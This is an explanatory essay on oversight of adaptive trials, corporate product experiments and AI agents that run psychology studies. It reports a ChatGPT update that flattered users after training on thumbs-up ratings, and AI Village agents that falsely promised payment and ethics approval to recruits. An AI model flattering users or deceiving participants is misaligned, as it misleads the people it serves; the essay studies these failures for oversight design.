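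Later trials had stopping rules, but committees could treat them as guidelines. According to maj-biostat's *Role of DSMB for adaptive trials*, a biostatistics notebook, most rules in current adaptive designs are binding, and committee members need much more preparation before they see data. The notebook concludes, oddly but reasonably, that junior people may suit these committees better because they have the time.

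Janet Wittes, a statistician who co-wrote a textbook on monitoring trials, raised a similar worry in a 2026 commentary on the article by Baas and colleagues. According to their rejoinder, she thinks adaptive designs are too nuanced for committees to handle. Baas and colleagues concede that the designs bring "unique conceptual complexities", which experienced statisticians have to explain to the members. But they think Wittes misreads the committee's job, which is to monitor safety and the balance of risk and benefit and to check that the trial follows its plan, not to reassess the algorithm's statistical merits halfway through. They argue that a committee that departs from the plan without a clear safety reason destroys the trial's statistical integrity.

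Giving a committee discretion over when to stop can increase the risk of a wrong conclusion. If a committee compares two identical drugs at five meetings, applies the usual 5 percent test each time and stops at the first positive result, it will find a false difference in about 14 percent of trials. Scott Berry, Donald Berry's son and the president of Berry Consultants, gives a related example in a podcast. He contrasts TRACK, a trial that its committee stopped as futile without a preset rule, with VICTORY, whose designers had set a futility threshold and simulated its effects beforehand. He prefers the second approach, which his firm sells.

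The FDA has been less strict than Baas and colleagues. It accepts that a committee's recommendations may deviate from the anticipated algorithm, according to *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a trade press report in Pink Sheet on the agency's 2019 guidance. People also disagree about whether the committee should operate the algorithm. Pink Sheet's *Best Practices For Adaptive Trial Designs Continue To Evolve* reports that participants at an industry conference thought doing so could conflict with the committee's responsibility for safety.

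### A rule that works and a reward that doesn't

We can test the reply to Wittes on the pneumonia trial. Suppose drug A gets patients off oxygen faster but damages the heart, so that 20 percent of patients on A die within 30 days, compared with 10 percent on B. The software works perfectly. A is ahead on day seven, so the odds reach the 80:20 limit in A's favor as soon as the rule allows.

When 30-day results are in for the first 210 patients, about 30 of the 150 on A and 6 of the 60 on B have died. The usual test gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the odds had stayed even, about 21 of 105 patients on A and 10 or 11 of 105 on B would have died, and the p-value would have been about 0.04. The algorithm has put 45 more people on the deadlier drug and weakened the evidence the committee needs to detect the difference.

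This is not obviously a clear safety reason. Deaths are the committee's business, but committees usually want much stronger evidence before they recommend stopping, and one that took the rejoinder strictly would probably wait. About 16 of the 90 remaining patients would die at 80:20, compared with 13 or 14 at 50:50 and nine if everyone got B.

Baas and colleagues leave room for a committee's judgment when something truly unforeseen happens outside the trial, but a badly chosen reward is a problem within the trial itself. They sensibly advise that a committee should not reopen the statistics. The choice of reward, however, is a medical question, and the doctors on the committee are well placed to see that the wrong one was chosen.

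Instead of stopping the trial, the committee can return the odds to 1:1 and let it finish. An analysis that compares the drugs within each period can treat this as one more change in the odds. The protocol could grant this power in advance, for example whenever there is at least a 90 percent probability that the leading drug has the higher death rate. In this case the probability is about 96 percent, starting from a uniform prior. If the two drugs were equally safe, a single check would reset the odds needlessly in about one trial in ten, but patients would lose little.

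This would be a preset rule of the kind Baas and colleagues favor, and the statisticians could simulate it. It would also partly address Wittes's worry, because the committee would have a question it can answer. The rule works only if someone has thought of a second outcome to check the reward against. In the Jordanian job program, the six-week survey was a poor reward but endangered nobody, so a committee restricted to safety would have had no grounds to intervene.

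### What regulators ask for

The FDA's 2019 guidance is not legally binding, but companies that want a drug approved have good reason to follow it. It is fairly permissive about response-adaptive randomization. The agency accepts that changing patients' odds of getting each treatment does not produce more false positives, as long as the analysis accounts for the changes. It considers the method best suited to trials where outcomes are known quickly.

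The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline known as E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers confirmatory trials, the large ones meant to settle whether a drug works. Changes to the trial have to be specified in advance. *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that sponsors should discuss with regulators, during planning, how the adaptations might affect who enrolls and how to interpret the results. The draft doesn't cover unplanned changes, including amendments that a monitoring committee proposes, so it wouldn't help a committee that wanted to reset the odds in the pneumonia trial without a preset rule for doing so.

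Drug companies welcomed the draft overall. According to Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026), their main complaint was that they would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one. Baas and colleagues would remove the difference by asking for a justification for both kinds of design. Berry Consultants argues in *Regulatory guidance adaptive trials and the misconception of efficiency* that when regulators reject an adaptive design as too complex, companies lack the resources for the separate studies it would have replaced, so they run a small, weak trial or skip the search for the right dose. The firm earns its income from adaptive designs, so it has an interest in this argument.

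E20, the ICH guideline on adaptive designs for clinical trials, was still a draft in the summer of 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the ICH assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice in June, but does not list E20 among the other guidelines that progressed. The European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still invited comments in August. The next assembly is on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

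The FDA also issued guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Adaptive clinical trial design*. The guidance matters for Thompson sampling, which starts from a prior. If the final analysis is also Bayesian, a prior can affect both who gets which drug and what the trial concludes. Designers can avoid the effect on the conclusion by using Thompson sampling to set the assignment odds and a conventional test at the end.

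Different rules apply to medical software that keeps changing after approval. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and then make the planned changes without a new application each time. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asked for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Such a plan has the same weakness as a preset allocation rule, which is that it covers only the changes somebody foresaw.

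Neither kind of rule gives much detail on the software that runs an adaptive trial. A commenter in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* asked for clearer expectations on validating digital systems, tracking versions and keeping records that auditors can check.

### How the Oralytics team watched its algorithm

The algorithm in the Oralytics toothbrushing trial had to make up to 11,060 decisions about 79 people, too many for a committee to review one at a time. The team had also registered the trial in advance, as its US government funding required, and changing the algorithm partway through would have made it hard for other scientists to know what they were replicating. Trella and colleagues therefore wanted the algorithm to run with as little intervention as possible, so they had to decide beforehand what should happen when something broke.

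In their guide to monitoring such systems, Trella and colleagues sort faults into three classes:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone gets an unreasonable number of prompts. They need immediate attention.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from personalizing its choices, for example when it cannot obtain recent brushing data. The developers get an automatic email but have more time to respond.
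- Green faults need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

The checks looked for too many or too few prompts, probabilities outside the agreed limits, failed requests for data and badly formatted data. The Oralytics team had little time to build its system, so staff checked for red faults by hand. MiWaves, the cannabis app, automated those checks and made them more detailed.

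Fallback rules turned many potential red faults into yellow ones. Every morning the Oralytics algorithm made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and the participant's phone stored it. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one. If the algorithm could not build a proper schedule, it chose each prompt by coin toss. If new data were missing or damaged, the algorithm saved them but did not learn from them. In MiWaves, the software that coordinated the app chose by coin toss when the algorithm failed to respond.

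All of these rules came into use:

- The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice. Participants got prompts from the stored schedules, and the developers had it running again the next day.
- It lost contact with its own database three times, so the people affected got schedules that ignored their brushing habits. The developers had still not found the cause when they published their account.
- As more people joined, the algorithm sent so many requests for data that the software supplying them began to ignore it. The developers had to redesign the requests.
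- On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody told the algorithm. Its list no longer matched the real one, and some people got the decision meant for someone else. The team fixed this within a day.
- The computer running MiWaves ran out of memory twice and the algorithm crashed. The team then added an automatic warning, which went off once more before the trial ended.

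In Oralytics, the software that passed the algorithm's schedules on to the phones did not wait long enough to collect them all, so some people received blank schedules. The checks on the algorithm did not catch this because the algorithm was working properly. Staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled, and they fixed the problem on the next business day.

For the participants, these faults meant a badly timed prompt or none at all. The MiWaves mix-up would be far more serious in a drug trial, where it could give one patient a drug intended for another. Tossing a coin when the software fails would work well in a drug trial too. In the pneumonia trial, for example, going back to even odds would give every patient a treatment that informed doctors still consider acceptable.

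No fallback could restore lost records, such as those of the seven Oralytics participants whose data a software fault spoiled. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that some red faults, including a failure to save data, have no obvious fallback. Their checks tested whether the system worked as its designers intended, but not whether the prompts were improving anyone's brushing or whether the penalty for sending too many was the right size.

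### What each layer catches

| Failure | Most likely to catch it | How it can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The rule announces too many false winners | Simulation before launch | The simulations leave out something that happens, such as a time trend |
| The worst-case odds are unacceptable | Ethics committee | Members approve a rule they do not understand |
| The software crashes or mixes up participants | Automatic checks and fallback rules | The fault lies in a connected system that nobody is checking |
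| The odds leak to doctors | Firewall | Doctors infer them from the assignments |
| A drug causes frequent, early deaths | Monitoring committee | Few patients are left on the other drug for comparison |
| Recovery rates drift during the trial | Final analysis | The planned analysis ignores time |
| The reward is a poor stand-in for what matters | Monitoring committee, if it sees a better outcome | Everyone sees only the reward |
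| A drug harms a small group of patients | No layer reliably | The group has too few patients in the trial |
| A drug causes harm years later | No layer during the trial | The trial has ended |

Simulation, ethics review and software checks don't test whether the reward is a good measure, so only the monitoring committee can catch the problem in the seventh row. The committee can compare the reward with other outcomes only if the protocol requires someone to collect them and the committee's reports include them.

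The last two failures would also go undetected in a trial with fixed odds, but an adaptive rule can make them harder to detect by leaving few people on one of the treatments. Even the favored drug may have too few patients to reveal a rare side effect. If 222 people in the pneumonia trial took a drug with a fatal side effect that strikes one patient in 500, there would be a 64 percent chance of seeing no cases.

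## What protects people when the experiment is not called research?

The pneumonia trial has its committees because laws and funders require them. A company that tries out a new feed or chatbot on its users usually faces no such requirement, even if it assigns people at random as a trial does. In the standard method, the A/B test, the company gives some users version A and others version B, then compares what they do. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer reports in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018) that Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and that a Facebook user was in about ten at any given time.

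### Whom the Common Rule binds

The main US rules on research with people are known as the Common Rule, because 15 federal departments and agencies adopted them in common. Under the text in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US health department, a study is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It is research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
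- It involves human subjects. Changing people's surroundings for research purposes and studying how they respond is enough.
- A federal body that has adopted the rule conducts the study, supports it or regulates it.

Drug and device companies have to follow FDA rules similar to the Common Rule, whoever pays for the study. Most universities apply the Common Rule to all their research with people, including work without federal money. A private company's product test usually fails the third condition because no federal body is involved, and often fails the first because the company wants to improve its own product, not to add to general knowledge.

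Whether an experiment counts as research therefore depends on what the investigators want the results for. In 2014 Facebook researchers published an experiment on how positive and negative posts in people's news feeds affected their mood. Meyer points out that if they had written it up differently, or not published it, the same experiment could easily have counted as quality improvement, which the rule does not cover. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that in hospitals, too, people may see evaluating a minor change to usual care as quality improvement, and that randomizing patients does not necessarily make it research.

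Extending the Common Rule to companies would not guarantee that they asked users for consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an ethics committee may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Minimal risk means no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life, so a test of two button colors would easily meet that standard. But the rule would still require someone outside the product team to consider the risk before the test began. Users of commercial products lack this review, which would protect them more than the consent requirement.

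Meyer doubts that simply applying the rule to companies would help, because they could relabel their studies as quality improvement and stop publishing them, and the public would know less.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company's use of personal data whether or not anyone calls it research. Coded data count as personal for a company that can link the codes to its users. Under the US Common Rule, a study that only analyzes coded records can fall outside the rules if the researchers have no access to the key. The GDPR requires the company to have a legal basis for using the data, but that can often be the company's own "legitimate interests" instead of the user's consent.

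The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, to assess risks to minors and to users' well-being. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Outside auditors check their compliance, but the companies do the assessments themselves, and neither law requires an ethics committee to approve an ordinary product test.

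### Experiments that nobody designed

It is harder to review an experiment in advance when no person designs it. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, then working at Microsoft, raised this problem in *Exploring or Exploiting* (2016), which discusses systems that run experiments on their own. They said companies were already trying out such systems on a massive scale. Controversy had centered on experiments on platforms such as Facebook, and they thought the particular risks of autonomous systems had received too little attention. They considered this urgent because the systems were reaching services that large populations depend on, including transport and health care.

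Suppose a navigation app uses a bandit algorithm to choose routes. The algorithm sometimes sends a driver down an unfamiliar road to learn how long it takes. An engineer wrote the algorithm, but no person chose or reviewed the test on that driver. If the road passes a school, the test also affects children who have never used the app.

Bird and colleagues asked how to design such systems, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards work poorly on them. Consent works poorly because a form can't describe an experiment that the system has not yet chosen to run. Meyer's proposal for ordinary company tests comes closest to solving this problem. She suggests broad consent, in which people agree once to a described range of studies, and a short quiz to check that they understand it. A separate document for research would draw more attention than the terms of service, which almost everyone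 accepts unread. The genetic testing company 23andMe asked customers for separate consent before using their individual data in research meant for general knowledge, but not before using data to improve its products.

Broad consent could work for a navigation app if the company could list the limits in advance, such as no detour longer than five minutes. It would not help the children at the school. Opting out also shifts the burden to the people who stay in. If the app needs 1,000 trial runs of a road and has 100,000 drivers, each driver has a 1 percent chance of making one. If half the drivers opt out, the chance for the rest rises to 2 percent.

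Researchers have made the most progress on the question of who is exposed. Work on bandit algorithms since 2016, including Baek and Farias's bargaining rule, can show how a system divides the burden of learning among groups and how to divide it more fairly. But Picard, at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, finds a tension between maximizing each participant's gain and meeting the fairness standards used in machine learning. No theorem can determine which standard is right, and companies are not obliged to adopt any.

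Accountability is less settled. The Oralytics team set limits in advance and kept records of faults, which shows that accountability is possible on a small scale, but Oralytics was a government-funded trial. The Common Rule does not require a US company to do either for a similar algorithm in a commercial product.

### The TikTok allegations

A lawsuit against TikTok contains an unusually detailed account of what can happen in product tests that no outsider reviews. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the company in 2024, and on October 7, 2026, a court made public new allegations from an updated complaint. No court has ruled on whether they are true.

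Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports claims that TikTok withheld a new safety feature from 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people. The feature was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The test allegedly began in 2021 and was meant to find out whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the platform. The claims draw on an earlier Bloomberg report about a confidential TikTok document. Reddick's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (2026) reports that the document concerned a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's internal review found that its protections "did not take effect on this user by design", because he was in the control group.

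That finding can't show whether the feature would have changed what happened to him. Comparing the two groups could show whether the feature reduced the number of distressing videos people saw, but the test was reportedly meant to measure viewing time.

New York also alleges that TikTok gave some users a dummy version of Algo Refresh, a tool that was supposed to reset their recommendations. In *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, Novak Jones (2026) reports for Reuters that, according to the complaint, thousands of people who turned the tool on in 2023, including teenagers and children, got the dummy version and saw no change in their feeds. The company allegedly compared them with people who had the working tool to study how long each group stayed and how the tool affected advertising revenue. The complaint quotes a TikTok product manager who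 objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "A placebo group completely conflicts with that."

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It confirmed in a court filing that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

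Claims Journal reports that TikTok withheld a new feature in the 2021 test, while Novak Jones reports that it turned safety features off. Withholding a new feature would leave people as they were before the test, but disabling safety features would make them worse off. TikTok's phrase "original experience" fits Claims Journal's description.

As reported, these tests used fixed groups, with no sign that an algorithm moved people between them as results came in, so they were not bandits. The test begun in 2021 left about nine in ten users with the protection. If it showed that the protection reduced viewing time, a person would still have had to decide whether to remove it.

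### What an optimizer would have added

Suppose instead that Thompson sampling had assigned the feature, with minutes watched as the reward. Say the feature shortens viewing by an average of one minute a day, and daily viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes across users. The algorithm starts by assigning users equally. If the results match the true averages, then once each group has 10,000 people, the next user has an 88 percent chance of going without the feature. At 100,000 people per group, the chance is 99.99 percent.

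The reported figures imply roughly 150 million US users, so those 200,000 people are a tiny share. Almost everyone else would lose the protection, compared with one in ten in the fixed test. Nobody would have to propose removing it, so there might be no meeting where a product manager could object.

A contextual bandit would find the people for whom the feature makes the most difference. Suppose the feature leaves most people's viewing unchanged but shortens it by ten minutes a day for those who have been watching one distressing video after another. Data from 200 of these viewers in each group would be enough for the algorithm to give them a 95 percent chance of going without the feature. It would have no reason to take the feature away from anyone else. The algorithm would withdraw the protection from the people it was built for, because it has the largest effect on the reward for them.

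The harm in this example comes from the choice of reward. If the same algorithm were rewarded for reducing the number of distressing videos people watch, it would soon give the feature to nearly everyone, and fewer people would go without it than in the fixed test.

### The ChatGPT update

A company can also choose a bad reward without meaning to put its revenue ahead of its users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

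OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspected that other changes contributed, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations.

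The company then ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and A/B tests, in which the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned with its tone and did not explicitly flag flattery. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable test results, and it launched the model because of the users' reactions. It has since called this "the wrong call".

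The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests, which helps explain why the tests did not catch the problem. An update that had learned to please users would do well on both. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

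OpenAI did not use a bandit here either. It trained the model, tested it on a fixed sample and then decided to release it, so people had several chances to stop the release. A system that updated itself directly from users' ratings would not have paused for people to do this, and the testers' doubts would have mattered only if somebody had given them the power to halt the system.

OpenAI said it would in future block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good, let some users opt in to early testing, and publish the known limitations of its updates. These are the company's own promises, and it can change them.

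### The case for testing

Meyer's defense of product testing starts from the fact that companies change their products anyway. She imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. The chief executive could send the letter to everyone and never learn whether it helped. Sending it to a randomly chosen half would show its effect, and the employees who got it would be treated no differently than if everyone had.

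People often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion. Other researchers found the same reaction when they repeated the original study, but they found it so inconsistently in six altered versions that they called it neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, dispute that conclusion, partly because the altered versions changed the scenarios in several ways at once. Whether the reaction is justified does not depend on how common it is.

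Testing can also prevent a great deal of harm. Suppose an update raises the share of users who report distress from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. If the company tests it on 50,000 people and compares them with 50,000 others, it should see about 600 reports against 500, a gap too large to blame on chance. The test distresses about 100 extra people, whereas releasing the update untested to ten million users would distress 20,000. But the test reveals this harm only if the company counts reports of distress. If it counts only thumbs-up ratings, the update may look like a success, and the company will release it with more confidence.

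The defense is strongest when either version would be acceptable for everyone and the company wants to learn which is better for users. Meyer accepts that the interests of companies and users can diverge. The casino company Caesars tested otherwise identical slot machines that kept either 5 or 7 percent of the money players put in. Players used both equally often but lost more on the 7 percent machines, which earned the casino 40 percent more gross profit. The company then moved all its machines to 7 percent. Meyer argues that if a 7 percent share is ethical, learning from an experiment that players will accept it doesn't make it unethical. That seems right, and it also means that an experiment can't excuse a version that would be wrong to give to everyone.

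By that standard, the two TikTok tests differ. The company was not obliged to invent the 2021 feature, and a temporary control group is a reasonable way to test a new protection. The control group becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence that the feature protects people, because Meyer, too, thinks randomizing is normally wrong when one option is known to be significantly worse. If the complaint is right about what the company measured, the test also wasn't designed to measure whether users were safer.

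The dummy controls fail more clearly, because giving every user a reset button that did nothing would deceive all of them, and giving it to only some still deceives those users. A dummy version is scientifically useful because it separates the effect of the tool from the effect of pressing a button. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason, but they tell participants beforehand that they may get one. Meyer thinks taking away people's choice is a problem when they have a right to that choice outside the experiment. These users had already chosen to use the tool by turning it on.

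People who tried to reset their feeds had shown that they did not want what kept them watching. Meyer considers time spent on Facebook a reasonably good, if imperfect, sign that people enjoy it, but for someone trying to reset a feed, it may be a sign that they don't.

Another part of the defense is that customers who dislike a company's tests can leave. Meyer accepts that this fails if the company has a monopoly or all its competitors impose the same terms. The argument is also weak for people who earn their living on a platform. In *The Experimental Hand*, Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran studied one of the world's largest online labor platforms and found three kinds of experiments on workers, which they call explicit, concealed and unbounded. Workers there lacked the relationships that employees in conventional organizations have relied on to protect their autonomy.

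Banning company tests would remove some of the best evidence about what platforms do to people. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency* argues that regulators need experiments to know whether to intervene and what will work, and that even the Digital Services Act gives them limited access. The US public learned of TikTok's 2021 test in August 2026, from a press report on a confidential document.

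## What changes when an AI system designs and runs the experiment itself?

The algorithm in the pneumonia trial can only change a patient's odds of getting each of two drugs, which doctors chose and an ethics committee approved. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that breaks a task into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. With access to a recruitment website, it can choose the question, invent the treatments, write the advertisement, decide how many people to enroll, analyze their answers and start another experiment.

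AI-run experiments are easy to try in psychology, because many studies need only a web page and a few minutes of each participant's time. Software can request paid participants through Prolific, an online platform. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, describes an online randomized trial of 1,193 people in which AI recruited the participants, assigned and delivered the treatments, and collected the data. The trial replicated eight classic findings, so its questions still came from people.

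### Software that proposes its own studies

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system that can also choose the research questions. Explore Science, an Australian company that employs several of them, owns the system. A master agent divides the work among other agents, which propose hypotheses, search the literature, write a protocol, calculate the sample size, set up recruitment, analyze the results and write a paper. Another agent compares the findings with statistical thresholds and decides whether to finish, revise the theory or run another experiment.

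For the demonstration, the researchers gave the system three existing tests: one of how precisely people remember what they have just seen, one of how well they rotate shapes in their heads, and a questionnaire on how vivid their mental images are. The system tested whether people who remember precisely are also good at mental rotation. It calculated that it needed 288 participants, and it found no link. It then designed two more studies that reused the same data. By its own calculation, one of these needed 566 people, about twice the 277 who had produced usable results, but the system still reported a negligible relationship.

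Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114 on average, while paying the participants cost about $4,500.

The researchers kept several controls. The system could use only the tools that an Australian ethics committee, Bellberry, had approved. It drafted the study on Prolific, and a person then checked the settings and published it. The software could have published the study with a single command, and Wehr and colleagues call the manual step "not technically necessary". Two experimenters watched the messages from participants throughout data collection, and the system never received identifying information.

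### Experiments that software launched

By 2026 two university teams had built systems that launch experiments without a person doing it. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Auto-Psych. In each cycle, it chooses the questions that best distinguish the current theories, posts them online and fits the theories to the answers. One agent then looks for faults in the leading theory, and others write new theories.

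The team applied Auto-Psych to three areas of psychology but recruited people in only two. In one, participants judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In the other, they guessed which picture a speaker meant by a single word. For the third, a game of guessing number patterns, the agents used answers from an older study. In all three, it produced theories that predicted people's answers better than leading theories from the literature.

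Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, asked people to choose between two made-up products based on expert ratings. Two agents each defended a theory of how people make such choices and proposed an experiment in which its theory should beat the other. After every round, the system revised or replaced the weaker theory. It arrived at a theory that was not among its starting ones, in which a one-point advantage counts for more at the bottom of the rating scale than at the top. In a follow-up study, new participants chose the product with the low-end advantage 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent predicted by a theory that treats all points alike.

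| | Wehr and colleagues | Auto-Psych | Automated Cognitive Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | Bellberry | Stanford University | Princeton University |
| Participants | 288 | 359 for coin flips, 1,799 for pictures, 1,225 in a follow-up | 250 in each of two runs, 150 in a follow-up |
| Who launched the main experiments | A person | Software | Software |
| What the AI system chose | Hypotheses, sample size, analysis | Which coin flips or pictures to show, new theories | Number and accuracy of the experts, rating scale, products, new theories |
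| What it could not change | The three tests, the consent form | The type of task, the consent form, the number of people per experiment | The type of task, the limit of 100 choices per person, the number of people per experiment |

The limits held, but the software had faults. An error in the template that the Stanford team gave its agents caused participants to see the coin-flip questions in order of how informative they were, instead of in random order. A bug also made the system discard six of eight theories before one experiment. Neither mistake could hurt the participants, because they were only judging coin flips.

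### Agents with no ethics committee

In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky describes an attempt with much looser limits. In the second half of 2025, the AI Village, a project that gives AI models their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, told six models to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The models chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and another model invented rooms and time slots for the sessions.

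The agents' drafts promised payment, ethics approval and confidentiality, although the agents had no money to pay anyone and no ethics approval. The organizers messaged the agents to ask them to reconsider. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it.

The agents then wrote emails, mostly to addresses they had made up, and posted on Twitter. In 30 hours spread over two weeks, they got 39 people to fill in a survey. It asked, among other things, how people felt about the last digit of their birth year, but the agents had left out the experimental condition, so the responses could not answer the experiment's question.

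AI models have since become much more capable. Auto-Psych, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 18 live experiments, although it relied partly on the researchers' templates. Better models would be less likely to forget the experimental condition. They might also be less likely to promise money they don't have, but a skilled agent that still did so could recruit thousands of people. In 2025, websites provided part of the protection by keeping agents out. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter banned Gemini, and OpenAI's o3 could not pass an audio test meant to exclude robots.

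### Rewarded for knowledge

A bandit in a medical trial raises participants' chances of a good outcome, as far as its reward measures that outcome. The AI systems in psychology have a different objective. Auto-Psych picks questions by their expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about which theory is right now − average uncertainty after people answer.

Information gain is measured in bits, and two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty. Suppose one theory predicts that 90 percent of people will pick the left-hand sequence of coin flips, and the other predicts 10 percent. After one answer, the theory that fits it better is 90 percent likely to be right. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the theories predict 55 and 45 percent, the gain is only 0.007 bits, so the algorithm asks people the questions on which the theories' predictions differ most.

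The formula doesn't account for how the experiment affects participants. This hardly matters with coin flips, but suppose an agent is comparing two theories of how people react to criticism. One theory predicts that 55 percent of people will give up on a task after mild criticism, and the other predicts 45 percent. For cruel criticism, they predict 90 and 10 percent. One participant who receives cruel criticism then yields about 73 times as much information as one who receives mild criticism, so the algorithm chooses cruel criticism. A bandit rewarded for participants' well-being would move people away from cruel criticism as soon as they reported distress.

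Medicine has the same conflict. Neyman allocation, which divides patients between treatments so that a trial has the most power, can put more patients on the worse treatment.

An AI scientist therefore takes participants' welfare into account only if somebody has written constraints that protect it, such as a consent form, a list of approved tasks or a minimum payment. In the Princeton experiments, the researchers paid 80 cents for a task that took six to eight minutes, or $6 to $8 an hour. An agent that set the pay and tried to learn as much as possible per dollar would have a reason to lower it until people stopped signing up.

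Human scientists also want knowledge, which is partly why ethics committees exist, and a trial with fixed odds doesn't steer its participants to the better treatment either. But an optimizer considers every option its constraints allow, so someone has to forbid many cruel experiments that a human psychologist would reject unprompted.

A bandit algorithm is not always better for participants than an information-seeking one. A bandit rewarded for minutes watched would have taken the safety feature away from TikTok's users and been rewarded indefinitely for keeping them watching. An information-seeking algorithm at least gets no reward for repeating an experiment once the answer is clear.

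### Rules and options that nobody can list

A trial's allocation rule is a formula, so statisticians can simulate it thousands of times before anyone enrolls. An AI agent's choices depend on a language model and on the wording of its instructions. Jagadish and colleagues tested their system on simulated participants who repeated their previous answer. The system discovered this pattern in all three runs when the instructions told each agent to defend a theory against its rival, but never when the instructions were neutral.

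Three runs are too few to say how often a system goes wrong, and running more would be expensive. At the cost Wehr and colleagues report, 1,000 rehearsals of a single study would take about 17,000 hours of processing and $114,000. Cheaper models would cost less, but a new model would behave differently, so the team would have to repeat the rehearsals.

Although the system built by Jagadish and colleagues is not fully predictable, it logs every proposed experiment, result and verdict so that other researchers can see why it dropped a theory. This is valuable for science, but auditors can find a harmful experiment in the log only after people have taken part in it.

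The requirement that a committee approve the options in advance carries over better. The Princeton system could set the number of experts, the accuracy of each one, the rating scale and the products, and a software check rejected any proposal outside the limits. With four experts and ratings from 0 to 5, there are 839,160 different pairs of products, too many for a committee to read. But the committee can approve the limits by judging the worst experiment they allow, much as it can judge a trial by its worst-case odds. Here, the worst a participant could face is a dull question about an imaginary product.

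This approach doesn't work when the agent writes freely. A single sentence promising payment can make an acceptable survey deceptive, and nobody can check every sentence a language model might produce. The Stanford team solved part of the problem by having software insert the researchers' consent form into every experiment. Software could insert the recruitment message and the terms of payment in the same way.

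Experiments with greater risks need more than a fixed boundary. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) warns that ethics committees may review AI projects too early, before the risks appear, and that the volume of AI-assisted research could overwhelm them. It suggests that funders, data access committees, journals and regulators share the work. London, who defended adaptive odds against their critics, was in the expert group behind the report.

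Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose matching the review to a project's stage and its potential effect on people. A committee could then review a project again when an agent moves from coin flips to health advice. But an agent can make that move within hours, so it would have to wait for approval before recruiting anyone.

### Who watches, and who can stop it

A data monitoring committee is separate from the people running the trial. In the Princeton system, one agent acted as a neutral judge, but the same language model also proposed the experiments and wrote the theories, so all three roles may miss the same problems. Wehr and colleagues came closer to real monitoring by having two experimenters follow participants' messages, because they could notice a complaint that the data didn't record.

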